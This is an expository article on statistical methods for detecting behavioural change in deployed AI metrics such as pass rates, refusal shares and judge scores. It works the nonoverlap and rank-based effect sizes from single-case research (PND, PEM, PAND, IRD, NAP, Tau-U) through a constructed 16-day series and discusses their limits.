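# Detecting behavioural change in deployed AI metrics: statistical methods and their limits

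## The monitored series and what counts as a change

Change detection is the part of statistics that deals with whether and when the process behind a series of measurements has changed. Factories use it to detect machines that have slipped out of adjustment. People who run or depend on AI systems have a similar problem. They compute daily numbers such as the share of test tasks the system passes, the share of requests it refuses or the number of incidents users report, and these numbers vary even when nobody has changed anything. If the pass rate is 58% on Monday and 52% on Tuesday, the system may have got worse, or the drop may mean nothing. Even developers can find it hard to tell which. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), faults in serving software degraded the answers of its Claude models in August 2025, and the company could not at first distinguish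 the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

### The kinds of number

A *monitored metric* is a number computed repeatedly from a deployed AI system. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on what people monitor after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts this material into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people fare with it, how well it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. The choice of statistical method depends more on the type of number than on its category, because different types vary in different ways.

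A *proportion* is a share of a known total, such as tasks passed or requests refused. It always lies between 0% and 100%, and it changes in steps. With 50 tasks, one more pass or failure changes the pass rate by 2 percentage points. If all n tasks had the same chance p of passing, independently of one another, the standard deviation of the pass rate (roughly, the typical distance of a result from the average) would be √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 tasks, that is about 7 percentage points at p = 57% and about 3 at p = 95%.

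Incidents are recorded as *counts*, which are whole numbers with no upper limit. When incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation of a monthly count is the square root of its average, so a system that averages four incidents a month will often have two or six. Rao and colleagues report that each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria, so counts also depend on the source. One workshop participant complained that incidents depend heavily on news coverage. A rise in the count may reflect more traffic or more news coverage.

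Response length is a *skewed amount*, meaning that most values are modest and a few are very large. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of language-model traffic in production, found that response lengths follow an exponential distribution. The median of such a distribution is only 69% of the mean, and about one response in twenty is more than three times as long as the average. A few very long responses can therefore move the daily mean even if the typical response length does not change.

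*Judge scores* need the most care. A second language model grades each response, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. These grades are ordered categories, so the step from 7 to 8 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, but an average treats all steps as equal. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), treating them as equal can reverse the direction of estimated effects, and collecting more data does not fix the problem. The paper proposes a model in which the probability of each grade depends on the ability of the graded system, the difficulty of the item, the severity of the judge and a separate threshold for each step of the scale.

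Grades also bunch together near the top. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges graded pairs of responses in which one was labelled as better. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the better response a strictly higher grade in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher grade in 92.6%. The remaining 42.5% were ties, so a small change can easily fail to show in the grades. A provider may also replace the model behind the judge without notice. For this reason *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, logs the judge's identity at every run, along with the mean score, the median score and the share of items at or below an alert threshold.

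### Where a change can come from

The behaviour of a deployed system can change through its weights, the serving software, the harness or the users.

A provider that retrains or replaces a model changes its weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, sometimes without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares a benchmark's original mid-August results for ChatGPT-5 with a later run in early October, both through the model's programming interface (API). In August, negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one. By October the ratio had reversed. The reversal looks real rather than a result of differences in testing, because ChatGPT-4o went through the same two tests and showed roughly equal rates both times. However, an outsider cannot tell whether new weights caused the reversal.

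A model with unchanged weights can behave differently after the provider changes the serving infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls this "version drift" and uses "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces or retires the model. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model was still available under its old identifier a year later, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

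A *harness* is the software around a model (system prompt, tools, memory handling) that shapes its behaviour without altering the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that three harness changes made the company's coding tool, Claude Code, worse in March and April 2026, while the API and the layer that runs the model were unaffected. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and added a system prompt line limiting answer length. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time to measure their effect, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

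Users also change, bringing longer documents and new kinds of task. In the *ServeGen* data, average prompt length varied over time by a factor of up to 1.63, and average response length by up to 1.46. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and Standhartinger, 2026) provides a full year of production records so that others can study how such workloads evolve. A fixed set of test tasks keeps these shifts from affecting the metric, but it misses whatever happens on the tasks users actually bring.

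Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes a deployed language model as a dependent process observed over time. At step t the model receives a prompt or context P<sub>t</sub> and produces a response R<sub>t</sub>. A user or tool may then give feedback U<sub>t</sub>, which may influence later steps. The response is drawn from a probability distribution Q<sub>t</sub>, which depends on the current prompt and everything that came before it. Q<sub>t</sub> also reflects the model, the rule for picking words, the retrieval system (which fetches documents for the model to use) and the conditions of deployment. The analyst reduces each interaction to a score and monitors the sequence of scores. In the simplest case, the scores follow one distribution, F<sub>0</sub>, before an unknown time κ, called the *change point*, and another, F<sub>1</sub>, afterwards.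 Xie considers this case too simple for most language-model systems, where the change may be in the distribution of the score *given* the past.

A system can change while its score stays the same, because the score contains much less information than the interaction behind it. Two versions of a model could each score 58% by passing 29 of 50 tasks, yet get different results on 42 of them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, addresses such cases by measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating. A share above zero is not necessarily a failure, since an update may be an improvement. The measure misses changes in the content of answers when both versions answer.

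### A constructed series

The worked examples from here on use one series small enough to check by hand. It gives the percentage of the same 50 tasks passed each day for 16 days. The numbers are invented and include a deliberate step change after day 8.

| Days | Percentage passed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 (baseline) | 58, 54, 60, 56, 62, 50, 58, 56 | 56.75 | 3.69 |
| 9–16 | 54, 50, 52, 56, 48, 52, 50, 54 | 52.0 | 2.62 |

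The fall is 4.75 points, or a little over two tasks a day. The two phases (stretches treated as one condition) overlap a good deal. Day 6, in the baseline, is worse than most of the later days, and day 12 is about as good as an average baseline day. Because the true answer is known, we can check whether each method got this series right, but we would need many series to estimate how often a method is right in general.

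### Noise, false alarms and power

*Noise* is variation that appears when nothing of interest has changed. For example, someone who steps on a bathroom scale twice in a minute may get two different weights. Language models are noisy partly because they normally pick each word with some randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The variation persisted even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always pick the most likely word.

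The baseline above has a standard deviation of only 3.69 points, when the formula for a proportion gives 7, because every run repeats the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the luck of which questions are in the test. Repeating the same questions shows only prediction noise, and a task that always passes or always fails adds none. Such tasks can be common. Over five identical runs of one coding agent, *AgentLens* (2026) found that 15 of 32 test points passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. Suppose that in the constructed series 22 tasks always pass, 15 always fail and the other 13 behave like coin tosses. The average is then 57% and the standard deviation 3.6 points, close to the baseline figures. But this small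 spread applies only to these 50 tasks, and another 50, equally good, might give a quite different average.

The *baseline* is the set of observations that the analyst treats as normal and compares later ones with. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes one way to measure its noise: comparing two samples from the same unchanged model as if they came from different models. Any difference between the samples is noise. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which repeating a query to the same version produced a different answer 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. A measure like the one in *RADE* has to be compared with this kind of baseline noise.

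A *false alarm* is a change declared when none has occurred. *Power* is the probability of detecting a change of a stated size when one has occurred, and it is generally lower for brief changes than for lasting ones. Making a rule stricter reduces false alarms but also reduces power. In the constructed series, a rule that declares a change on any day more than 1.5 standard deviations below the baseline mean (below 51.2%) correctly flags days 10, 13 and 15, but also flags day 6, a false alarm. Moving the limit to two standard deviations (49.4%) removes the false alarm but leaves only day 13. This also lengthens the *detection delay*, the time between a change and its alarm, because the alarm now comes on the fifth day after the step instead of the second. A report of "no change" therefore means little unless the reader knows how large a change the method could have missed, and Kaplan wants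 that figure stated alongside any such result.

*Autocorrelation* is dependence between observations close together in time, such as the tendency of warm days to follow warm days. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the same physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no overall drift, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the averaged scores, with a swing of 0.139 from peak to trough on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who tested the model at a high-scoring hour one week and a low-scoring hour the next could have mistaken this variation for a decline.

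### Four questions in three settings

People often confuse four questions about a change: whether it occurred, when it occurred, how large it is and what caused it. Size is the easiest to misinterpret, because one can compute a difference between any two stretches of data. In the constructed baseline, the average falls 3.3 points, from 58.0 on days 1 to 5 to 54.7 on days 6 to 8, although nothing happened in that period. A test can also provide strong evidence that a change occurred but very little information about when. Identifying the cause requires information from outside the series, such as a log of updates or an experiment that restores the old prompt.

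The difficulty of the other questions depends on what the analyst knows beforehand. If an operator installs a new system prompt on the morning of day 9, the analyst can split the series at that date and compare the two phases. This works only if the date comes from a source other than the data. Without a date, the analyst has to search the series for a change. A sixteen-day series can be split in fifteen places, and an analyst who tries them all and keeps the most striking result will often find an apparent change in pure noise.

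Monitoring a live stream is harder still, because the analyst must decide each day without seeing later data. A daily check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days, if the days are independent. Xie describes the alarm as the first time a statistic computed from all the scores so far exceeds a limit b. The analyst sets b high enough to keep false alarms rare, but a higher limit also delays the detection of real changes.

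The same model change can put a provider and its customers in different settings. The provider's engineers know the date of the change, but customers may not. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements, and that they missed the promised period in both cases that could be checked. Customers may therefore have to search past data or monitor incoming data to find when the change happened.

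## Percentage-of-data measures of change

Psychologists and special educators have long had to judge changes in short series without a control group. In *single-case research*, they record one person's behaviour repeatedly and compare phases with and without a treatment. The simplest version is the AB design, in which a baseline phase (A) comes before a treatment phase (B) (Daza, 2026, *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*). Single-case designs are common in special education. *Procedural sensitivities of the non-overlap effect sizes for single-case designs* (Pustejovsky, 2015) cites a review of interventions for autistic children in which 89% of 456 studies used them. Researchers in this field developed several effect measures that express change as a percentage of observations, and these can also be applied to AI metrics.

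A monitored AI metric resembles single-case data because it tracks one system, usually with no untreated copy to compare it with, and often has only a few observations. Autocorrelation is also a common problem in both. Another review that Pustejovsky cites, covering more than 400 single-case designs, found an average baseline of 10.2 observations, with a range from 1 to 89.

The main difference is that a single-case researcher plans the treatment and so knows when it starts. The researcher can also withdraw the treatment and reintroduce it, which is called a reversal design. If the behaviour changes each time, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. An operator who can restore an old system prompt can do the same, but a customer whose provider has replaced a model usually cannot, and may not know when this happened.

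### The four measures

Psychologists usually use these measures to detect improvement. Someone monitoring an AI system will more often want to detect deterioration, which is a fall in a pass rate but a rise in an incident count. The analyst should choose the direction before looking at the data. *Effect size definitions and mathematical details* (Pustejovsky, Swan and Chen, 2026) gives formulas for both directions. The formulas for a decline apply to the constructed series, with days 1–8 as the baseline and days 9–16 as the later phase.

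The *percentage of nonoverlapping data* (PND) dates from 1987 and is the oldest of the four measures. It is the percentage of observations after the baseline that lie strictly below the lowest baseline value. In this series, the lowest baseline value is 50, on day 6. Of the eight later observations, only the one on day 13, at 48, is lower. Those on days 10 and 15 are also 50, so they do not count. PND is therefore 1/8, or 12.5%.

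The *percentage exceeding the median* (PEM) compares later observations with the baseline median instead of the most extreme baseline value. For a decline, it is the percentage of later observations below that median, with ties counting as half. The sorted baseline values are 50, 54, 56, 56, 58, 58, 60 and 62, so the median is 57. All eight later values are below 57, so PEM is 100%.

The *percentage of all nonoverlapping data* (PAND) uses every observation in both phases. The analyst removes the fewest observations, from either phase, needed to leave every remaining baseline value above every remaining later value. PAND is the share of observations left. In the constructed series, removing 50 and 54 from the baseline and 56 from the later phase leaves a lowest baseline value of 56 and a highest later value of 54. Removing only two observations cannot separate the phases, so PAND is 13/16,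 or 81.25%.

The *improvement rate difference* (IRD) starts from the same removals but compares the two phases. It treats the removed observations as overlap and divides them equally between the phases. Here, each phase gets 1.5 of the three. This means that 1.5 of the 8 baseline days count as low (18.75%), along with 6.5 of the 8 later days (81.25%). The difference is 0.625. For m baseline and n later observations, the general formula is

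IRD = 1 − [(m + n)² / (2mn)] × (1 − PAND).

When the phases are equally long, IRD reduces to 2 × PAND − 1, so it adds no information to PAND. An older version of IRD does not divide the overlap equally. It is the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether a day is in the later phase and whether it counts as low. It gives 0.63 for the constructed series.

Researchers have proposed benchmarks for these measures, but applying them to the series gives conflicting results, from no effect to a strong one for the same 16 numbers. Under guidelines from two of PND's originators, a PND below 50% indicates an ineffective treatment. An IRD between 0.50 and 0.70 indicates a medium effect. According to Alresheed, Hott and Bano (2013), in *Single Subject Research*, a PEM of at least 90% indicates a highly effective treatment.

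### How one observation can determine PND

PND depends on a single baseline value, here the lowest, which is often the least typical. If the system had passed two more tasks on day 6, that day's score would have been 54 instead of 50. Five of the eight later days would then have been below the baseline minimum, giving a PND of 62.5%. If the system had passed one task fewer, the score would have been 48 and PND would have been 0%. PEM, PAND and IRD would have stayed the same in both cases.

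The same problem occurs in real data. *Supplementary materials for "Procedural sensitivities of effect sizes for single-case designs"* (Pustejovsky, 2017) calculates the measures for three young children with disabilities. Other researchers had recorded how often each child played with toys unprompted, before and after giving the child a choice of preferred toys. Here the measures are used to detect an increase in this play.

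| Child | Mean before | Mean after | PND | PEM | PAND | IRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 8.5% | 14.8% | 0% | 100% | 77.3% | 0.54 |
| Vai | 48.9% | 51.3% | 0% | 70% | 62.5% | 0.23 |
| Sam | 41.5% | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 86.7% | 0.70 |

Amy played in 40% of the observed intervals during one baseline session, but in no more than 20% during any other. Her highest figure after the change was 27.5%. That one baseline session makes her PND zero, the same as for Vai, whose average hardly changed. PEM avoids this problem, but it is the same for Amy's rise of 6 points as for Sam's rise of 37, because it doesn't measure how far observations are from the median. In the constructed series, if the system had scored 56% on every later day, the average would have fallen by only 0.75 points, but PEM would still be 100%.

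### Why PND depends on the length of the baseline

PND also depends on the length of the baseline, even when the process stays the same. If the observations are independent, come from the same process and have no ties, then any later observation is as likely as each of the m baseline observations to be the lowest of the m + 1 values. It is therefore below the whole baseline with probability 1/(m + 1). PND is the proportion of later observations that are below the whole baseline, so its expected value is also 1/(m + 1), however long the later phase is.

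This gives 25% for a baseline of 3 observations, 9% for 10 and about 1% for 89. Pustejovsky credits Allison and Gorman (1994) with demonstrating this dependence on baseline length. Ties lower the expected value a little, because a tie with the minimum does not count. Ties are common in a metric such as the constructed pass rate, which can only move in steps of 2 points.

A longer baseline should make the comparison more reliable, but it also tends to reduce PND when there has been a real change, because it is more likely to include an unusually low value. With only the first five days of the constructed series as the baseline, the minimum is 54 and PND is 62.5%. Adding days 6 to 8 lowers PND to 12.5%.

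For eight baseline days, the expected PND without a change is 11.1%. The observed 12.5% is almost exactly that. It would be a mistake to read it as evidence that one eighth of the later days were affected. The other measures also have to be compared with what they would show if nothing had changed:

| Measure | Constructed series | Average with no change | Chance of a value at least this high with no change |
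|---|---|---|---|
| PND | 12.5% | 11.1% | 50% |
| PEM | 100% | 50% | 1–4% |
| PAND | 81.25% | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| IRD | 0.625 | 0.26 | 4.4% |

These figures assume that the days are independent and that no two have the same value. Every ordering of the eight baseline and eight later days by value is then equally likely, so one can count the orderings that produce a given result. The lowest of the 16 days is equally likely to be in either phase, so PND is above zero half the time. The figure for PEM is a range because the baseline median lies between two observations, and its exact position depends on the shape of the distribution.

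PEM, PAND and IRD thus provide some evidence of the step after day 8, and PND provides none. This holds only because the date was not chosen by looking at the data. An analyst who noticed the chance dip after day 5 and split the baseline there would find two of the next three days below the earlier median of 58 and one equal to it. PEM would then be 83%, which would look like a clear decline.

### Pustejovsky's simulations

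Pustejovsky used simulation to test how much these measures depend on how a study is run. Each simulation alternated episodes of behaviour with pauses, both of random length, and scored the result as a human observer would. Observation sessions lasted 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes, and each phase had 5, 10, 15 or 20 sessions. The treatment reduced the behaviour by 0%, 50% or 80%. Pustejovsky simulated 10,000 studies for every combination and averaged the results.

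When the treatment halved a behaviour that initially took up 20% of the time and occurred twice a minute, the average percentage of non-overlapping data (PND) ranged from 42% to 94%, depending only on session length and the number of baseline sessions. By the usual benchmarks, the same treatment could appear ineffective or very effective.

Session length matters because a longer session averages out more random variation, leaving less overlap between the phases. The number of test tasks has the same effect on a pass rate. If an operator used 500 tasks a day instead of 50, with the same mix of easy and hard tasks and independent results, the baseline standard deviation in the constructed series would fall from 3.7 points to about 1.2. A drop of 4.75 points would then leave very little overlap, and all four measures would be close to their maximum, although the system had deteriorated by the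 same amount.

PEM also depended on the scoring rule. For the same halving of the behaviour in 5-minute sessions, average PEM was 79% when a simulated observer checked whether the behaviour was occurring at the end of each 30-second interval, and 97% when the observer marked whether it had occurred at any point in each 10-second interval. An AI operator faces a similar choice when deciding whether a task counts as passed if any of several attempts succeeds or only if the first does, and values calculated under different rules are not comparable.

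The percentage of all nonoverlapping data (PAND) and the improvement rate difference (IRD) depend on the length of both phases. With 10-minute sessions and no treatment effect, average PAND ranged from 59% to 81% and average IRD from 0.17 to 0.41. Part of the reason is that PAND has a minimum well above zero. Removing the entire shorter phase always eliminates the overlap, so with 5 observations in one phase and 20 in the other, PAND cannot fall below 80%. An operator who compares a long baseline with the first few days after an update could easily mistake such a value for strong evidence of a change.

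Pustejovsky concludes that these measures should not be used to compare the size of effects across studies that follow different procedures. They behave more like test statistics, which grow with both the size of a change and the precision of the data. PND's originators had described it as a measure of how convincing an effect is. The simulations are limited because Pustejovsky had little empirical data to check their model of behaviour. The exact ranges for real treatment effects depend on that model, although the 1/(m + 1) result does not.

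*Procedural sensitivities of effect sizes for single-case designs with behavioral outcome measures* (Pustejovsky, 2019) finds an advantage in measuring the size of a change with the *log-response ratio*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later mean to the baseline mean. This measure was insensitive to the number of observations and the length of sessions, though one of the recording methods still affected it. In the constructed series, it is ln(52/56.75) = −0.087, a fall of 8.4% from the baseline mean. Unlike the percentage measures, it should not grow just because the operator tests more tasks each day.

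### The case for the percentage measures

Scruggs and Mastropieri (2013) acknowledge in *PND at 25* that PND was controversial from the beginning. It still became the most common effect measure in reviews of single-case research. Kavale, Mathur and colleagues analysed the recommended alternatives in *Right reason in the integration of group and single-subject research* and endorsed PND. Researchers also use the newer measures. For example, the 2026 study *Using Coding to Improve Executive Functioning in Children with Sickle Cell Disease* reports IRD and a measure that compares every pair of observations.

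Percentage-of-data measures are popular partly because they are simple. Alresheed and colleagues point out that anyone can calculate them from a graph with a pencil. An operator can tell a colleague that the metric was below its earlier median on all eight days after an update, without first explaining a statistical model. The measures also use only the order of the values, so they suit judge scores, whose steps may be unequal, provided that the daily figure is a median or the share of scores above some grade rather than a mean.

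Parker, Vannest and Davis (2011), in *Effect size in single-case research*, made the broadest comparison of these measures. They described nine nonoverlap measures and applied seven of them to 200 published series to see how the values were distributed. A measure whose values bunch together cannot distinguish well between effects in that range. Moeyaert and Fingerhut (2022), in *Quantitative Synthesis of Personalized Trials Studies*, cite evidence that PAND separates the weakest tenth of effects but has difficulty with the most successful fifth of treatments. Published series can show where values bunch, but they cannot show which measure is right, because nobody knows the true effect in each series. Simulations can test that, and they contradicted an assumption in the 2011 paper that PAND would average 50% when a treatment has no effect.

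Supporters also value these measures because they do not require a distributional model, such as a normal curve, which is often implausible for short series of behavioural data. But the results still depend on the distribution, as the effects of session length show. Without a model, it is harder to know how much a result would vary if the study were repeated. According to Pustejovsky and colleagues, no standard errors or confidence intervals are available for PND, PEM, PAND or IRD. Counting orderings can show how unlikely a value would be if nothing had changed, but not how precisely the value measures a real change.

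Another common argument for these measures is that they agree with the visual reading of a graph. The evidence for this is mixed. Pustejovsky cites some studies that found moderate or strong agreement and a critique that found the measures did not match visual judgements well. Visual judgement is itself an uncertain standard, since Alresheed and colleagues cite research in which people reading the same graphs often disagreed. The measures also discard the order of observations within each phase, which a reader of the graph can see. If a pass rate had been falling steadily since long before an update, PND could reach 100% even though the update made no difference.

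*Analyzing Two-Phase Single-Case Data with Non-overlap and Mean Difference Indices* defends descriptive measures on different grounds, arguing that they are less likely than significance tests to lead researchers to make unjustified inferences or to reduce a result to a yes-or-no verdict. This is a good reason to use them to describe a graph, but an operator must decide whether to reverse an update, and a PEM of 100% may prompt a reversal just as readily as a significant test result would. Before acting on such a value, the operator needs to know how often it would occur without a change, given the length of both phases and how the split date was chosen.

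## Rank-based measures that compare every pair of observations

PND uses only the most extreme baseline day, and PEM uses only the baseline median. *Nonoverlap of all pairs* (NAP) compares every baseline observation with every later one. Parker and Vannest proposed it for single-case research in *An Improved Effect Size for Single-Case Research* (2009) and tried it on 200 published comparisons of two phases. Other fields already used the same quantity under different names. In classifier evaluation, it is called the area under the curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

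### Calculating NAP and Tau

The direction of interest is again a decline. A pair consists of one baseline day and one later day. It scores 1 if the later day is lower, one half if the two are equal and 0 if the later day is higher. NAP is the total score divided by the number of pairs, which is mn for m baseline and n later observations. The constructed series has 8 × 8 = 64 pairs:

| Baseline day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
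|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage passed | 58 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 62 | 50 | 58 | 56 |
| Later days that are lower | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Later days that are equal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7.5 |

The scores add up to 55, so NAP is 55/64, or 0.86. This total is also the *Mann–Whitney U statistic*, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. NAP is therefore U divided by the number of pairs.

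NAP estimates the probability that a randomly chosen later value is lower than a randomly chosen baseline value, plus half the probability that they are equal. Pustejovsky (2016), in *NAP SEs and CIs*, calls this θ. If nothing has changed, θ is 0.5, however long the two phases are. This is one reason *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes*, a chapter of a guide to combining single-case studies, gives for preferring NAP to PND.

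*Tau*, also called *Cliff's delta*, is NAP rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so Tau = 2 × NAP − 1. It is the number of pairs that fall minus the number that rise, divided by the total number of pairs. In the constructed series, 52 pairs fall, 6 rise and 6 are equal, so Tau is (52 − 6)/64 = 0.72.

A single odd day has limited influence on NAP because it belongs to only some of the pairs. If the system had passed 54% of the tasks on day 6 instead of 50%, NAP would have been 0.92. At 48%, it would have been 0.84. Even if the system had failed every task that day, NAP would only have fallen to 0.83. The changes to 54% and 48% affect PND far more.

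NAP also separates cases that score the same on the simpler measures. For the three children whose toy play Pustejovsky analysed, NAP is 51% for Vai, 75% for Amy and 94% for Sam. PND is the same for Vai and Amy, and PEM is the same for Amy and Sam.

### The rank test and the uncertainty of NAP

Unlike the percentage measures, NAP has a standard test. If both phases come from the same distribution and the days are independent, U has an average of mn/2 and a standard deviation of about √(mn(m + n + 1)/12). Here these are 32 and 9.5, so the observed 55 is 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, so a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time without a change.

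Counting orderings gives nearly the same answer. Of the 12,870 ways to divide 16 days of different rank into two phases of eight, 95 give a U of 55 or more. The chance of a fall at least this consistent is therefore 0.7%, compared with 4.4% for the observed PAND and IRD. NAP gives stronger evidence from the same series because it also uses the ranking of the days within the range where the phases overlap.

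A test that pools the 800 individual task results gives a much larger p-value. Dependence between repeated measurements can make ordinary tests detect effects that do not exist (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025, *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*).

The 64 pairs come from only 16 days, so they are not independent. If they were, the standard error of NAP when there is no change would be 0.06. The correct formula, √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), gives 0.15.

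Pustejovsky found in 2016 that a popular online calculator reported standard errors for NAP twice as large as this formula gives, because it used the formula for Tau. But even the correct formula applies only when nothing has changed. A 95% confidence interval calculated with it around 0.86 runs from 0.57 to 1.15, although NAP cannot exceed 1.

Pustejovsky recommends better methods, including one that Newcombe published in 2006. It calculates a separate standard error for each possible value of θ and keeps the values that are compatible with the observed NAP. For the constructed series, this gives a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.96, so a random later day may be worse than a random baseline day only slightly more often than not, or nearly always. In Pustejovsky's simulations, Newcombe's intervals were generally accurate when each phase had at least ten observations and θ was below 0.9. They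 missed the true value too often with the shortest phases, so the interval for this series, which has eight days per phase, may be somewhat too narrow.

### What ranks discard

Manolov and Tanious (2024), in *Assessing Nonoverlap in Single-Case Data*, review NAP's strengths and four difficulties with it: it is hard to show on a graph, it has a ceiling, it ignores trend, and its p-values have limitations. They propose additions to the graph and extra numbers to address the first three.

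One of these numbers is the proportion of observations in the zone where the phases overlap. In the constructed series, this zone runs from 50%, the lowest baseline value, to 56%, the highest later value. It contains 11 of the 16 days, although NAP is 0.86. When the phases do not overlap, NAP is 1 however far apart they are, so Manolov and Tanious suggest reporting the distance between them.

NAP can fail to reflect how far apart values are even when the phases overlap. Day 13, at 48%, is already lower than every baseline day. If the system had failed every task that day, the later mean would have dropped from 52% to 46%, but NAP would still be 0.86. This insensitivity is useful if the extreme value is a recording error, but it can hide the difference between a real outage and a slightly poor day, which matters to an operator.

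Like the percentage measures, NAP rises when a larger test set makes the metric less noisy. If the daily values were normally distributed with the means and standard deviations of the constructed series, the expected NAP would be about 0.85. For the same fall, using 500 comparable tasks a day instead of 50 would raise it above 0.99.

A change in spread can leave NAP at exactly 0.5. Suppose the pass rate had alternated between 46% and 66% after day 8. Every baseline day would be higher than four later days and lower than the other four, so half of the pairs would show a fall and half would show a rise. NAP would show no change even though the system had become much more erratic. An analyst who cares about reliability also has to compare the spread of the two phases.

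Like the percentage measures, NAP ignores the order of the days within each phase. This matters most when the metric was already rising or falling before the date of interest. Chen and Liang (2026), in *Design-based effect sizes and their synthesis in randomized multiple-baseline experiments*, show that if a series rises at every observation and the treatment has no effect, NAP for an increase is 1 wherever the treatment starts.

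The same happens with a decline. Suppose a system passes one task fewer each day, so that its pass rate falls from 62% on day 1 to 32% on day 16. An update after day 8 has no effect, but the pass rate on every later day is lower than on every baseline day, so NAP is 1. Comparing means has the same problem. According to Chen and Liang, a linear trend adds, on average, half its slope times the number of observations to the difference between the phase means. In this example, that is 16 percentage points.

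### Tau-U and its two definitions

Parker, Vannest, Davis and Sauber proposed *Tau-U* in 2011 as a family of measures that can correct for trend in the baseline, the later phase, both or neither. The commonly used form corrects only for baseline trend.

Tau-U uses two counts. S<sub>AB</sub> is the number of between-phase pairs that fall minus the number that rise, which is 46 in the constructed series. S<sub>A</sub> is the same difference within the baseline, comparing each day with every later baseline day. The eight baseline days form 28 pairs, of which 14 fall, 12 rise and 2 are equal, so S<sub>A</sub> is 2. Tau-U subtracts S<sub>A</sub> from S<sub>AB</sub>, leaving 44.

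What comes next depends on the version. *What is Tau U* (2016) traces two formulas that share the name:

- The original paper divides by the number of all pairs in both counts, mn + m(m − 1)/2. For the constructed series, this gives 44/92 = 0.48.
- The review of nine measures in *Effect size in single-case research* divides only by the number of between-phase pairs, mn. This gives 44/64 = 0.69.

The online calculator also uses the second formula, which is probably why it became so common. The two formulas can give quite different values. For one example in *What is Tau U*, the original formula gives 0.54 and the second gives 0.74. A benchmark for a "large" effect under one formula does not apply to the other, so anyone reporting Tau-U has to state which formula or software they used.

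The original formula lowers the result even when there is no baseline trend to correct. If S<sub>A</sub> in the constructed series were 0, Tau-U would be 46/92, or 0.50, compared with a Tau of 0.72. With eight days in each phase, no baseline trend and no overlap between phases, Tau-U could reach only 64/92, or 0.70.

### The objections to Tau-U

Neither formula removes a trend. In the example of the system that passes one fewer task each day, S<sub>AB</sub> is 64 and S<sub>A</sub> is 28. A measure that fully corrected for the trend would give 0, because the update had no effect. Tau-U gives 0.39 or 0.56, depending on the formula, because both formulas subtract one count from another and leave the trend in the values being compared.

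The size of the correction also depends on the length of the phases. In the version that divides by mn, it equals the rank correlation between time and outcome in the baseline, multiplied by (m − 1)/(2n). Suppose an operator has 16 baseline days with a moderate downward trend (a rank correlation of 0.5 in the direction of decline), followed by days that are all lower than the whole baseline. Tau-U is 0.25 after five such days and 0.75 after fifteen, although Tau is 1 in both cases because the phases do not overlap. The problem remains if the divisor is the total number of pairs, as Tau-U then rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

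The version that divides by mn can also go beyond the usual limits of −1 and 1. Its maximum is (2n + m − 1)/(2n), which is 1.44 for two phases of eight days and 3.9 for 30 baseline days and 5 later ones, which is a common split soon after an update. Even values within the usual limits are hard to interpret, because 0.8 means something different when the maximum is 1.44 than when it is 3.9.

Tarlow (2017), in *An Improved Rank Correlation Effect Size Statistic for Single-Case Designs*, objects to Tau-U for several of these reasons. Tarlow adds that analysts cannot graph the correction, and that it controls trend too weakly to prevent frequent false positives. *Introduction to Case-Specific Effect Sizes* notes that the standard errors for Tau do not apply to Tau-U, and that nobody has derived separate ones.

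### Baseline-corrected Tau

Tarlow's replacement, *baseline-corrected Tau*, removes an estimated trend from the data before comparing the phases. *Tau BC*, the documentation of a software package for single-case research, sets out the steps:

1. Calculate the slope between every pair of baseline observations: the difference in value divided by the difference in time.
2. Take the median of these slopes, known as the *Theil–Sen slope*. A few unusual days have little effect on it.
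3. Extend a line with this slope through both phases and subtract it from every observation.
4. Calculate Tau from what remains.

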